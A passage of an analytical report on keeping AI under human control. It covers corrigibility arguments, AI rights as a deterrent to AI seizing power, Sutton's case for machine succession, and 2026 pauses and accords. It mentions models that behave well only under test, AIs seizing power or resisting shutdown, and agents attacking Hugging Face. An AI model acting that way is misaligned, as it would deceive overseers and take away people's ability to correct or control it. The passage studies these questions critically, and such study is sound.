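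Adewumi and colleagues respond less convincingly to the objection that human involvement slows everything down. They answer that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of worth. Even if that is true, someone waiting for a cure might gladly accept it. A better answer is that people can oversee a machine without approving every step, as when a person sets an insulin pump's target and checks the results later. Adewumi and colleagues let developers decide what responsible oversight means in each case, which is sensible but makes the rule easy to evade. They also point to a sharp rise in reported AI incidents since early 2023, but that partly reflects the much wider use of AI, and few if any of the systems involved met their definition of fully autonomous.

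Anthropic takes a more gradual approach in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. For now, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, although Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. It considers giving AI power that people can't take back a much bigger step, and wants to avoid it where possible.

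The argument for having AI accept human correction is that nobody can yet verify a model's values. Accepting correction causes little loss if those values are good, and could prevent a disaster if they are bad. If the chance of bad values is 1%, accepting correction is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in the bad case is more than 99 times the loss it causes in the good one (0.01 × harm prevented > 0.99 × loss). An AI that could seize a country's power grid seems to meet that condition easily, but one that schedules dentists' appointments may not.

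A gradual approach also needs someone to decide when a system can be trusted with more power. A developer has commercial reasons to decide early, and a model that recognises tests can behave well only until it has more power. People also disagree about where the process ends. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether AI companies' plans amount to letting their own AIs take over for good reasons. He thinks most company leaders don't want this but have no better plan, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. But Mowshowitz says that Barak's plan depends on limiting the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

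### Merging with machines, giving them rights or letting them take over

Estep thinks people should merge with AI instead of trying to stay in charge of it. He believes the merger has already begun, because language models consist of patterns from human thought. Later hybrids might represent a person or a whole group, and needn't look human. He would let AI improve itself with people involved, avoid unnecessary barriers to its growth, and help the major systems combine into one global system. He expects that system to have little reason to expand at people's expense, because it would have no rivals.

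Estep's best argument is that if machines become better than people at nearly everything that gives people fulfilment, keeping the two separate may leave people safe but with nothing important to do. But a model that has learned from human writing hasn't merged with anyone in a way that protects them. Combining all the major systems would also remove the independent checks that people need to correct a mistake, and Estep is only guessing that the combined system would be content. People who couldn't afford to merge, or didn't want to, would also need protection.

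In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine capable AIs whose goals differ from people's. People might switch the AIs off, and the AIs might seize power. Each side knows this, and each is better off striking first. To make peace more attractive, Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade, and they would lose those gains if they went to war.

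Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to the AI, and each year there is a 90% chance that it will continue for another. Peace is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to the AI, so it has no reason to attack if it would gain less than that. But if the AI becomes so capable that human work is worth only 1 a year to it, peace is worth only 10. Salib and Goldstein reply that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, just as a lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the typist can live on the wage. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the lorry, but most were no longer used because they cost more to feed than their work was worth.

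Rights would also give AIs money and legal protection, making them more materially independent. Granting these rights too early could therefore help create the rivals they are meant to pacify, so the proposal makes most sense for AIs that already have lasting goals and could resist people.

AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and in later interviews that people should prepare for machines to succeed them. He argues that nobody can stop researchers from working out how intelligence works, because no single authority runs the world. He also argues that researchers won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He thinks people can choose to see these machines as their offspring and be proud of them. Roboticist Hans Moravec had already called such machines humanity's "mind children" in a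 1988 book.

Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be a terrible loss. Parents may hope that their children will surpass them, but they don't usually agree to die early for that to happen. Sutton can reply that people's distant descendants would be very different from people today anyway. If the machines had experiences and good lives, the universe might not be worse off, but nobody knows whether they would. By every standard in this report, including survival, succession would still be bad for the people who were replaced.

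### What companies and governments did in 2026

In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the AI industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody overtakes. Siegler noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, though the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release. That month, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said had come at a "real competitive cost".

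In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been improving extremely fast since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards, and governments would seek a global agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

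On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that broke its promise might be embarrassed, but no court could enforce it.

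Both companies went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause is partial, because smaller research projects continue. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, dozens of engineers have moved from work on the models' capabilities to work on safety and security.

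Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait about 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about 16% of that time, and a 90-day wait would keep it out until the next one was trained. The company could still use older models, so even the longer wait would slow progress rather than stop it. The law would also require risk assessments and independent tests, and let regulators block dangerous models.

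The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human freedom. They could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

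OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much autonomy a system has, so a model has the same perplexity whether it drafts emails for approval or runs a power station alone.

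Critics disagree about whether these plans are too strict or too weak. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for training AI, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. Others accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. On the other side, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and people would lose its benefits.

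In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front while setting a good example. He thinks this encourages other companies to copy Anthropic's speed and its safety practices, which he considers inadequate. The best defence of Amodei's plan is that he wants legal limits for everyone, so that careful companies don't fall behind. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether they could do so legally. For now, Anthropic decides for itself when its next model is safe enough to train, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.
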